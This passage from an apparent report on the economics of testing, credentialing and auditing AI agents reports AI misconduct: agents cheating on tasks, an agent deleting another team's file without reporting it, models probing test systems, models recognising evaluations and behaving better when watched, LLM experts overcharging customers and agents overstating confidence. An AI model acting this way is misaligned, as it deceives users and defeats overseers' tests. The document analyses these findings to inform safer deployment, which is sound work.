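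In the last row, the test also has to be extremely good. Suppose it passes every safe model and catches nine in ten dangerous ones. About 1 in 10,000 models that pass is still dangerous, and a disaster is a loss of 1,000,000. Giving a passing model full access therefore carries an expected loss of about 100, which cancels the value of its work. The company should keep the restrictions whatever the result, so the test has no value. To justify full access, the test has to miss fewer than about 4 in 100 dangerous models, so an ordinary test may have no value in the cases where perfect identification is most valuable.

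### Large differences in how often models cheat

Real models differ a great deal in measured conduct. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

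| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, which adds that the tracker should help companies judge the risks of using particular models. A company whose tasks resembled the test could avoid about 180 instances of cheating in every 1,000 runs by switching from Gemini 4 Hydrogen to GPT-6.2 Astra. But the tracker was only days old in early December, and neither Gray Swan nor these news reports checked whether any company had switched models or had fewer problems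 as a result.

Gray Swan pays to test each model once, and any number of buyers can use the result. The cost per buyer is therefore small, and even a modest improvement in buyers' choices could justify the test. However, a model that careful buyers reject is still available to everyone else, so some of the harm will move to them.

A model's cheating rate can also vary between tests. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on cheating by five models in its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's three models tried to cheat in 11.4 to 14.1 per cent of attempts, and Anthropic's two in 7.8 and 9.1 per cent, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Anthropic's models did better in these tests, although OpenAI's best model did better in Gray Swan's. The models and tasks were different, so the results don't conflict, but a buyer who chose by developer would have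 chosen differently in July and December. UK AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its detection program may have missed some cheating.

Giving every model the same rule can reduce cheating without anyone sorting aligned models from misaligned ones. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, with and without instructions not to cheat. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent under the strictest instructions, which listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The study measured a change in the models' conduct, but only in a test.

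But the instructions increased cheating in four models, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's systems. A company relying on the common rule would want to know whether its model was one of those four. Testing each model could be worthwhile even where a common rule accounts for most of the improvement, as long as the company is willing to change the rule or the model.

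### Models that suspect a test

A model can fake good conduct by behaving well during a test, though it can't fake an ability it lacks. Fudenberg and Liang cite earlier work by Eric Chen, Alexis Ghersengorin and Sami Petersen on testing an AI repeatedly without revealing which tasks are real. With enough tests, a misaligned AI that can't reliably remember earlier tasks either reveals its misalignment or behaves well throughout. This result depends on the AI being unable to tell tests from real work.

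Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29 per cent of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. In a later government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). These figures come from different tests, so they don't show how fast suspicion is growing. However, the technical report behind the AISI post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

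A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for sorting only if it changes what the model does, and a small experiment suggests that it sometimes does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes adding one line to a task to say that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent of runs. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. If an obvious test had the same effect elsewhere, it would miss about four fifths of Fable 5.2's cheating, far too much for the dangerous-model example above. However, the result comes from a couple of days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

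OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

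A test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is in use. The laboratory then gives a misaligned model too much access, or wrongly excludes a useful one by restricting or delaying it. Hsu and Arnesen's results cover ordinary safety decisions and don't show how a model with harmful long-term aims would behave.

These findings have mainly changed how laboratories treat their tests. OpenAI has started tracking the gap between tests and real use, and the Institute for Security and Technology argues for relying less on pre-release tests and more on gradual release with continued monitoring. Neither has measured whether these changes reduce harm.

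They also make it harder to tell which half of Proposition 3 applies. Evaluation works best if more capable models are less biased. In Gray Swan's results, one of OpenAI's newest models has the lowest cheating rate. If more capable models are also better at recognising tests, that low rate could reflect this skill as well as better aims.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

The clearest case of a test changing a decision came in September 2026. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met its standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

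The tests met Hirshleifer's condition because OpenAI acted on the result. It is harder to say whether users were better off, because many would have continued with an older model. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused 8 serious incidents per million tasks. Shelving it avoids 3 incidents per million tasks, not 8, if the older model causes 5, and adds 1 if the older model causes 9. Users also lose whatever the new model would have done better. The reports on the decision don't include the comparisons needed to measure the benefit.

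OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which includes a section on deception. The model's cheating rate of 0.8 per cent in Gray Swan's test is good news for its users, but it can't show what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done, or whether releasing that model with tighter permissions would have been better than not releasing it.

The closest evidence to a measured outcome comes from another OpenAI model. After the model misbehaved during long tasks, OpenAI paused its use inside the company and built new tests from those failures. It found that improving the model's results on these tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. Developers used the tests to correct the model, not to decide whether to exclude it. In the purchasing example, too, better training helped more than identification. However, OpenAI was judging its own work and introduced closer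 monitoring at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the tests.

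## Would verified identity and testing improve markets for AI agents?

A company can limit what a model does on the company's own systems, but it has less control over an agent that another firm runs. Before hiring such an agent, the company needs to know who is responsible for it and how well it works. Payment networks and standards bodies are building identity checks to establish who is responsible and tests to measure how well agents work.

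### What the checks can establish

In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International announced a shared "know your agent" framework for AI agents that shop for people. According to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*, the framework would link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business, assess the agent against security and behaviour requirements, and monitor it afterwards. The companies are working through a platform convened by Singapore's financial regulator. The framework is at an early stage and has no specifications, governance or timeline (Vaughn 2026, *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard*).

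Visa and Mastercard already have separate systems for verifying agents, and the internet company Cloudflare checks agents for both. In the process that Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* describes, an agent signs each request with a secret key. Cloudflare then confirms that the signature matches the agent's key, that the request hasn't expired and that it isn't a repeat of a recent one. These checks show that the request came from whoever holds the key, but a careless agent can pass them as easily as a careful one.

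Identity checks can still help honest agents. PYMNTS's *The KYA Moment* notes that agents work continuously and retry quickly, which fraud systems treat as signs of criminals' software. A shop that can see who authorised an agent, and within what limits, has less reason to refuse it. So the checks could reduce wrongful refusals without measuring an agent's quality.

Basic questions about agent identity remain open. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper, the American standards agency NIST asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for only one task. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Anonymity is already a problem in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a leading standard for connecting agents to outside tools. South (2025) warns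 in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation, that MCP's open registration method creates large numbers of anonymous clients.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for documenting an agent's quality. It describes what a bank's agent may do and how reliably it stays within those limits. The bank first states the agent's limits and reliability itself, then tests the agent in its own systems. At the highest level of verification, an independent assessor runs the same tests. The record covers one agent with particular tools and permissions, so changing the model or adding a tool can invalidate it.

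### When a credential makes reliability pay

Neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol that lets agents call each other, has a field for an agent's reliability. Gaurav Mittal's *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* works out what happens in a market without this information and how a credential could change the outcome.

In Mittal's simulation, a reliable provider is right 92 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 55 per cent. If a correct result is worth 100 to a buyer, and buyers pay what they expect the work to be worth, being recognised as reliable raises a provider's price by 37, from 55 to 92.

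If making claims costs nothing, unreliable providers make the same claims as reliable ones, so buyers pay everyone the price of average work. A provider that spends money on becoming reliable still receives that price, so no provider spends it. Work across the market is then right 55 per cent of the time.

A credential can change this in the same way as education in Spence's model. It separates the two types under two conditions:

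**Cost to a reliable provider ≤ gain from recognition**

**Cost to an unreliable provider > gain from recognition**

A credential that costs a reliable provider 5 therefore works if it would cost an unreliable one more than 37. Reliable providers then keep 32 of their gain, so any provider that can become reliable for 32 or less has a reason to do so.

In the simulation, half the providers start out reliable. Almost none are still reliable after a few rounds without a credential, but with one, the share of reliable providers settles at 58 per cent. Mittal stresses that the simulation illustrates the theory and doesn't test it, because it involves no language models and the reliability of each provider is an assumption.

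The gain is larger when agents pass work along a chain. If five agents in a row must all be right, and their errors are independent, a chain of unreliable agents succeeds 5 per cent of the time and a chain of reliable ones 66 per cent. Checking each agent's output and catching half the errors raises the reliable chain's rate to 82 per cent. Buyers can do this checking without knowing any agent's type.

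### Does the credential raise total surplus?

Mittal shows that a credential can make providers more reliable, but doesn't compare total surplus with and without it. If every provider works either way and prices equal the expected value of the work, the comparison is:

**Net gain = newly reliable providers × (37 − cost of becoming reliable) − all reliable providers × cost of the credential**

Suppose there are 100 providers, the credential costs each reliable provider 5, and any unreliable provider can become reliable for 10. Every unreliable provider then becomes reliable, because each gains 37 for a total cost of 15, including the credential. The result depends on how many providers were already reliable.

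| Already reliable | Total without credential | Total with credential | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,500 | 7,700 | 2,200 |
| 50 | 7,350 | 8,200 | 850 |
| 80 | 8,460 | 8,500 | 40 |
| 95 | 9,015 | 8,650 | −365 |

The first row, Mittal's case, is the most favourable to testing because no provider in it would be reliable without the credential. In a real market, buyers notice some bad work and stop hiring the agent responsible, so some providers have a reason to be reliable anyway. Those providers must also pay for the credential once buyers expect it. In the last row, 95 providers who were already reliable pay for the credential, and five others improve because of it.

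Mittal wants old evidence to expire whenever a provider changes its underlying model, so each change would require a new test. If each provider changed its model once during the period, the cost of a credential would double to 10, and the net gain with 80 providers already reliable would fall from 40 to −460. Frequent updates could make an otherwise worthwhile credential wasteful, unless retesting costs much less than the first test.

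Unreliable providers may also take the test. The formal model assumes that each provider knows whether it is reliable, but Mittal worries most about agents that fail to detect their own errors. Providers that trust such agents will pay for tests they fail, a cost the formula omits.

In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to make it much cheaper to verify identities. They also warn that agents won't necessarily make markets more efficient, since easy-to-send job applications have already flooded employers.

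### What free new names cost honest newcomers

A record of past conduct could reduce the need for tests, but only if a dishonest operator can't abandon a bad record and start again under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes what happens when new names are free.

In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the record attached to each name. Some players leave after every round, and the same number of newcomers arrive.

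When names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round, and almost nobody cheats. If players can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer. The group could deter this by ending all cooperation after anyone cheats, but then one mistake or one malicious player would ruin the market for everyone.

The alternative is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by having established players sometimes cheat them in their first round. If a tenth of players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings to deter cheating among themselves. At that rate, an established player who cheats another gains 1 immediately but loses about 1.11 in the next round by returning as a newcomer. Since there is a one in ten chance of leaving before then, the expected loss is 1, just enough to offset the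 gain.

Each time an established player cheats a newcomer, the newcomer ends up 2 worse off and the established player 1 better off, so the pair loses 1 in total. If α is the share of players replaced each round, the loss as a share of full cooperation is

**α / (2 − α)**

This is about 5 per cent when a tenth of players change each round and 11 per cent when a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large market with occasional mistakes, no other equilibrium does noticeably better. Newcomers have to be worse off than established players, because otherwise players would gain by cheating and returning as newcomers. The least wasteful way to make them worse off is to transfer value from them to established players. Having honest newcomers charge low prices therefore wastes less than limiting them to small trial jobs, because the buyer benefits from a low price.

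AI agents make the problem worse because operators can copy and replace them at almost no cost. If each new version of an honest agent starts without a record, the market has more newcomers, and distrust of them does more harm. An operator could also build a good record with one agent, run 100 copies under the same name, and cheat 100 customers before the first complaint appears, while losing only one reputation.

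Records would work better if they were tied to an agent's operator, as the payment networks plan, and if agents with short records could take only a few jobs at a time. Tying records to operators fails if operators can cheaply set up new companies.

Another possible remedy is to charge for names. The fee is a transfer of money, so it need not waste anything, but Friedman and Resnick show that one fee rarely suits everyone. Suppose a tenth of players leave each round, and money matters only a hundredth as much to rich players as to poor ones. The fee has to be about 111 to stop rich players from cheating and returning under new names. Poor players gain only about 10 from their whole time in the market, so they would stay out.

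Friedman and Resnick prefer giving each person one permanent name per market. The issuer doesn't have to learn which name belongs to whom. A person puts a letter containing a chosen name into an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. The issuer checks that this person hasn't already had a name in that market and signs the envelope unopened. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter, proving that the name is valid. Encryption can do the same electronically. Newcomers no longer need to accept worse treatment at first, but everyone depends on the issuer to give each person only one name per market.

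### Markets where language models buy and sell

Erlei and Meub (2026) tested related ideas in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, using agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Four experts competed for four customers, each of whom had a small or a big problem. A cheap treatment solved only small problems, and an expensive one solved both. Only the expert knew which treatment a customer needed, so it could give the cheap one to a customer with a big problem and charge the higher price.

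In some markets, customers could recognise an expert from earlier rounds. In others, treatments were verifiable, so experts could charge only for the treatment they provided. There were 15 markets of each kind, and each ran for 16 rounds. Some experts had no stated goal ("default") and others had instructions to maximise their own income ("self-interested"). The table compares these experts with people in an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. The first three rows show how often customers with big problems got the cheap treatment.

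| | Neither | Recognisable experts | Verifiable treatment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| Default AI experts | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Self-interested AI experts | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Total income, default AI | 234 | 322 | 129 | 242 |
| Total income, self-interested AI | 244 | 156 | 158 | 201 |

Recognition and verifiability made human experts considerably more honest but had little effect on AI experts, partly because the customers' agents chose mainly by price and kept hiring cheap experts who cheated them. When customers could recognise self-interested experts, they earned 55 in total, although they would have earned about 102 by refusing all treatment.

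The evidence that identity or verifiability reduces total income is weaker than the evidence that neither did much to stop fraud, because the markets in the first column probably had unusually many small problems. If half the problems are big and every customer gets the cheap treatment, total income should average at most 192. The totals in that column are 234 and 244, even though almost nobody with a big problem got the right treatment.

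Changing the experts' goals had a much clearer effect. When Erlei and Meub told experts to care about fairness or total income, most of the fraud disappeared and total income rose to about 340 to 350 in markets without verifiability. However, the experts told to care about total income charged so little that they often lost money.

These results come from one model, in a setting where customers could learn only from their own experience. A public record or an independent test might work better, especially if the customer's agent refused to hire any expert with a bad result. But neither can deter bad behavior by experts if customers' agents ignore it.

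### When agents exaggerate their confidence

An agent with a verified operator and a good test score will still fail at some tasks, so buyers also want to know how confident it is about each task. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies agents that earn a fee whenever a user hires them, even if they fail. The user can also do the task herself, which always works but takes more effort.

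The researchers told a language model its true chance of success on each task and let it choose what confidence to report. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. On average, a user who believed these reports would lose 68 per cent of what she could have gained from an honest agent.

Arghal and colleagues attributed about 29 per cent of this loss to users taking the reports at face value. A user who understood how the agent reports could avoid that part. The other 71 per cent comes from information that the reports no longer contain. If an agent reports high confidence on both easy and hard tasks, no user can tell from the reports which tasks are hard. Fully understanding how the agent reports would therefore reduce the loss only from 68 to about 48 per cent.

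Too much suspicion can also harm users. When every agent exaggerates, a trusting user is worse off than if she never hired one, unless at least 64 per cent of agents are highly able. But above 73 per cent, she does better than a user who understands the exaggeration but underestimates how many agents are able. The suspicious user wrongly excludes agents that are worth hiring.

An independent test of ability could correct that pessimism, but it wouldn't restore the lost information about individual tasks. A buyer who learns that an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time still doesn't know which tasks it will fail.

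A better reputation could even encourage exaggeration. In the theory, an agent whose reputation would survive a failure claims high confidence every time. The language model did so less often than predicted because it underestimated how secure its reputation was. These losses come from a two-round model with a perfectly logical user, so they may differ for real customers. But the language model also became more overconfident on real mathematics questions when it earned a fee for being hired. When it reported confidence of 90 per cent or more, its accuracy was 74 per cent with the fee, compared with 87 per cent when the researchers asked how confident it was without offering a fee.

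### Shutting out all AI programs

A website that can't tell useful AI programs from harmful ones may exclude them all. Many news publishers have blocked AI crawlers, which collect pages for training models and answering questions. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) compared publishers that blocked crawlers with others that had not yet blocked them or never did. The main sample had 30 newspaper publishers, and the main results cover the period before Google added AI summaries to its search results in May 2024.

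Publishers that blocked crawlers had about 7 per cent fewer weekly visits over the next six weeks. Some of the missing visits could have been by bots, so the researchers also used records of American households' browsing. Those records gave a similar estimate, but the true effect could have been anywhere from a fall of about 15 per cent to a rise of 2 per cent. The effect was no longer statistically clear after about 20 weeks, and the smallest publishers showed no fall.

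Zhao and Berman think AI answers probably mentioned the blocking publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. If readers went to another newspaper instead, the publisher's loss would be larger than society's. These publishers refused whole groups of crawlers without testing which were useful, so the study measures the loss from blocking them all. Verified identity could let a publisher admit only crawlers that send it readers, but nobody in the study tried this.

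AI laboratories face a similar choice with models that are good at finding security flaws, because both defenders and attackers want to use them. A laboratory could check each applicant's identity and work before giving access. Suppose 990 defenders each gain 10 from such a model and 10 attackers each do 300 worth of harm. The net benefit of open access is 6,900. If vetting costs 1 per applicant, stops nine attackers and wrongly refuses a tenth of the defenders, the net benefit rises to 7,610. But if those nine attackers do half as much harm with another model, it falls to 6,260, which is less than under open access. A low rate of misuse among approved users therefore doesn't show that vetting helps.

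### The power of whoever issues the credentials

If most buyers rely on one issuer, operators it rejects may lose most of their customers. Merchants can already set rules for agents on their sites and "rely upon Cloudflare as the validator", according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping*. This saves each merchant from building its own checks, but a dominant validator could gain power over operators.

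An issuer with no competitors can also charge far more than a test costs. In the earlier example, where recognition is worth 37, suppose the cost of becoming reliable varies evenly between 0 and 60 across providers and a test costs 2. If the issuer charges 2, 58 per cent of providers become reliable, and the average net gain is about 10.2 per provider. The issuer's most profitable fee is 19.5, but at that fee only 29 per cent become reliable. The average net gain falls to about 7.7, of which the issuer takes 5.1. The fee itself only moves money from providers to the issuer, so the net gain falls because fewer providers become reliable.

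Having several issuers could lower fees but may duplicate the tests. South warns that separate company systems would force developers to build the same connections repeatedly and would create different security weaknesses. In the report's opening example, with 950 honest agents and 50 dishonest ones, a perfect test was worth having only if it cost less than about 5.26 per honest agent. If agents worked on three payment networks and each network ran its own check costing 3, the total of 9 would be well above that limit, while a single shared check costing 3 would be worthwhile. The Next Web reports that Ant's chief innovation officer told CNBC an agent registered with Ant wouldn't need to register again with Visa or Mastercard. Each network would still make its own decisions, so one mistaken refusal need not shut an agent out of all three.

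Sellers can also offer too little proof because they ignore what buyers would save on their own checks, as Xie (2026) shows in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*. They can offer too much if the proof helps them charge higher prices.

Proof may also fail to resolve the two sides' disagreement. Suppose a seller's agent promises to leave the buyer a fifth of the product's value, and the buyer's agent insists on a fifth. If the seller's agent values the product at 110 and the buyer's at 100, the seller asks for 88 and the buyer will pay at most 80. The sale fails even if the seller's agent proves it kept its promise, because the two agents disagree about what the product is worth.

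Mittal suggests making issuers easier to check. An issuer would publish a signed record of each test so that others could repeat it, and buyers would compare the issuer's predictions with the results they got. This would expose invented scores, but it might not reveal that the issuer had chosen tests that favour certain providers. Buyers who trust no issuer can still test an agent on a task whose answer they already know. That limits an issuer's power over buyers with enough work to justify their own tests, but someone hiring an agent for a single job would still depend on the credential.

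## How can sorting be made worth its cost?

Most of the waste so far came from honest agents spending time or computing power that nobody got back. Harder tests don't reduce that waste, and the cross-subsidised menus that worked for insurance would pay dishonest operators to take part. Better designs would use up less time and computing power, or burden mainly the people they are meant to deter, though each kind fails under some conditions.

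### Deposits that honest agents get back

In the base example, a perfect test costing 3 per honest agent brought the market's total to 6,650. Suppose the platform instead takes a deposit from every agent and returns it after a month unless buyers catch the agent cheating. Cheating gains an operator 40, and buyers detect it half the time. With a deposit of 80, an operator who plans to cheat expects to lose 40, which cancels the gain, so that operator stays away.

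An honest operator gets its deposit of 80 back and loses only the interest, about 0.33 for the month at 5 per cent a year. The market is then worth 9,183. The deposit separates honest operators from dishonest ones cheaply because a dishonest operator expects to pay about 120 times as much for it as an honest one. In Spence's example, education cost less able people only twice as much as it cost more able people.

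The deposit has to be at least the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection. If buyers detect only one case of cheating in ten, the deposit has to be 400, which costs an honest agent 1.67 a month. The perfect test is cheaper if buyers detect fewer than about one case in 18. Slow detection also raises the cost. If the flaws in a contract review take two years to appear, the platform has to hold the deposit of 80 for two years, which costs 8. Deposits therefore work better for purchases whose delivery is easy to check than for legal advice.

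The platform doesn't need to know who the operator is because it already holds the money, which helps where operators can take new names for free. But it has to take a deposit for each job in progress, because an operator could otherwise cheat many customers at once and lose only 80.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows that a deposit can make cheating more tempting when capital is expensive. In the paper's model, a cheat forfeits the deposit once, while an honest agent pays to keep it locked up in every period. Suppose an operator counts each year's income as worth 10 per cent less than the previous year's. If capital costs 5 per cent a year, locking up 100 permanently costs the operator the equivalent of 50 today, less than the 100 a cheat loses. At 15 per cent, it costs 150, so cheating is more tempting than it would be with no deposit.

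Gatta and colleagues also find that a good reputation can increase temptation, because customers trust the agent with more money. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 a year for a fee of 5 per cent and discounts the future at the same 10 per cent. Staying honest forever is worth 500 to it, and stealing one year's money is worth 1,000. Doubling its business doubles the extra 500 it would get by stealing. With a fee of 20 per cent, staying honest is worth 2,000, so a larger business makes the agent more reliable.

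Some honest operators can't raise a deposit. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing markets of AI agents, sets deposits by the risk of the job. Even a reduced deposit for high-risk work is $324,000, which costs about $89 a day to lock up, so only operators with cheap capital can reasonably take part. The proposal suggests that small operators pool their money. But if ten operators share a deposit of 80 equally, a member that cheats gains 40 and loses only 8 of its own money when buyers catch it. The pool would have to vet its members or make cheaters repay the others.

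Customers can instead withhold payment until the work is evaluated. Under ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026 for the Ethereum blockchain, the customer pays into escrow and an evaluator decides whether to release the money or refund it. The operator doesn't have to put up any capital, but it can lose only the price of the job, which may be much less than it could steal.

Platforms will also keep some deposits by mistake. If they wrongly keep 1 per cent of honest operators' deposits each month, each honest operator expects to lose 0.8 a month, more than twice the interest. The loss is a transfer, so it doesn't lower total surplus until operators leave. At an error rate above about 12 per cent, even an operator that keeps the full 10 its agent creates would lose money by staying. Platforms have a reason to find fault if they keep the forfeited deposits, and customers have a reason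 to complain falsely if the deposits go to them.

### Rare audits with large penalties

A platform can also check a few agents at random and fine those that cheated. Becker (1968) pointed out in *Crime and Punishment* that catching offenders takes police and court time, while a fine costs society almost nothing because somebody else receives the money. This favours fewer checks and larger fines.

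Suppose an audit costs 3 and always reveals cheating, and a dishonest operator gains 40 by cheating. A platform that audits half of its agents needs a fine of 80 to cancel that gain, and one that audits a tenth needs a fine of 400. Auditing a tenth is cheaper, but the operator may not have 400 or may disappear before paying. The platform can avoid this by collecting the fine in advance as a deposit. Larger deposits allow fewer audits but cost more interest, and the cheapest combination is a deposit of about 170 with audits of about one agent in four.

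| Design | Cost per honest agent | Market total | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test at entry | 3.00 | 6,650 | Honest agents pay even if few agents cheat |
| Deposit of 80, buyers detect half of all cheating | 0.33 | 9,183 | Some honest operators can't raise it |
| Audit one in ten, fine of 400 | 0.30 | 9,215 | Cheats may not pay |
| Audit about one in four, deposit of 170 | 1.41 | 8,156 | Honest operators bear both costs |

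All four totals assume that the dishonest agents do no harm elsewhere.

Audits can also focus on suspicious claims. In Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), one party must pay to check the other's income. Suppose a firm owes its investor 40 less after a bad year than after a good one. The investor never needs to audit a firm that pays the full amount, and needs to audit only some of the firms that report a bad year. If a firm loses 100 when an audit exposes a lie, auditing four such reports in ten is enough to make lying unprofitable. Townsend noted that government audits of banks were already somewhat random. An agent platform could likewise audit only agents that report unusual costs.

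Townsend showed that the checking rate could fall almost to zero if the punishment were severe enough, but real offenders may not respond that way. Becker cites estimates for seven American felonies in which the chance of conviction usually deterred people more than the severity of the punishment. If dishonest operators are similar, auditing one operator in ten and fining cheats 400 will deter less than auditing half and fining cheats 80.

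### When the culprit can't pay

Courts can punish cheaters by making them pay compensation after they cause harm, which spares harmless agents from any check. But someone who has only $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a liability of $100,000 than one of $30,000, as Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. People who can't pay for all the harm they might cause therefore take too little care and do too many risky things.

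Suppose an operator with $30,000 in assets can spend $2,800 on precautions that reduce the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10 to 2 per cent. The precautions prevent an expected loss of $8,000. If the operator is liable for any accident it causes, it still can't pay more than $30,000, so the precautions save it only 8 per cent of that, or $2,400, and it doesn't take them. Under a negligence rule, a careful operator owes nothing, so the precautions remove the whole 10 per cent chance of losing $30,000. That saves the operator $3,000, so it takes them. Shavell therefore finds the problem less serious under negligence, although a court then has to decide what proper care was, which may be difficult for a new kind of agent.

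Insurance could cover the rest of the loss, but an operator with few assets has little reason to buy it, because seven tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the operator would never have to bear. If the law required insurance, an insurer that could observe precautions would charge careless operators more. The insurer would then be sorting operators, and it would lose money if it sorted badly. If the insurer couldn't observe precautions, the insurance would weaken the operator's reason to be careful.

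A bond has the same limitation. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes that a firm should lose at most its bond if its agent causes harm while acting within authorised limits, but face unlimited liability if the agent causes harm outside them. This encourages firms to keep agents within the limits, but a bond smaller than the possible harm still gives them too little reason to prevent accidents within those limits.

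Money also can't make leaked secrets private again or restore deleted records that have no backup. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends requiring human approval before irreversible or high-value transactions. It also recommends cancellation periods for high-value commitments. These let people reverse some mistakes, but people react slowly, and an agent may have resold the goods long before anyone objects.

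### Certificates that reveal less

Spence's able workers spent so much because employers could see exactly how much education each person had. *Signaling Design* (Camboni, Niu and colleagues, 2025) models profit-seeking schools that decide what employers see. In the model, students need a school to get a job, and a single school earns the most by giving everyone the same certificate. With Spence's numbers and half the students able, it charges each student the average wage of 1.5. Nobody makes wasteful effort, 100 students produce 150, and the school collects all of it in fees.

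Competing schools cut their fees to zero, but also attract able students by letting them prove their ability. Able students each spend 0.5 on proof, as in Spence's cheapest separating outcome, and the total falls to 125. Students now keep all of it, so they have good reason to prefer competition even though it wastes 25. Competition among certifiers of AI agents could have a similar effect if each offered a more detailed benchmark than the last.

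This ranking can reverse if bad hires do damage and students can't afford high fees. Suppose an able worker produces 2 and a less able one loses the employer 1. A single school would like to charge 2, which only able students would pay. If nobody can pay more than 1, the school also admits half of the less able, and the total falls from 100 to 75. Competing schools would keep out all the less able. The total would then be only 50 if proving their ability cost able students half as much as it would cost the others, but 90 if it cost them a tenth as much.

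A certifier that can observe quality may also choose to reveal little about it. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, found that a monopoly certifier may earn the most by reporting only whether quality exceeds a minimum, and can still take a large share of the gains from trade. Competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything.

*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) shows how a certifier can make money from a certificate that contains no information. In the paper's example, sellers' chances of having a good product range evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers want larger amounts of better products. Trade without certificates creates a gain of 0.25 per seller. If the certifier charges 0.25 for the certificate, buyers assume that a seller without one has the worst product. All the other sellers pay, and the certifier takes the whole gain from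 trade without increasing it.

The certifier can earn more by offering the same certificate at many public prices. A seller with a 50 per cent chance of a good product pays 0.25, and one with a 90 per cent chance pays 0.81. Buyers learn each seller's chance from the price and choose more suitable amounts, so trade creates an average value of 0.33. The price is a transfer to the certifier, so sellers don't need to spend any effort. But each seller's revenue equals the price it paid, so sellers have no positive reason to choose the price that matches their true chance.

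A free and accurate product test would raise the average to 0.5. The certifier doesn't offer one in this example, because the certifier would then have to let good sellers keep more of the gain. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should encourage certifiers to test more, since a monopoly certifier already has reason to reveal what sellers know.

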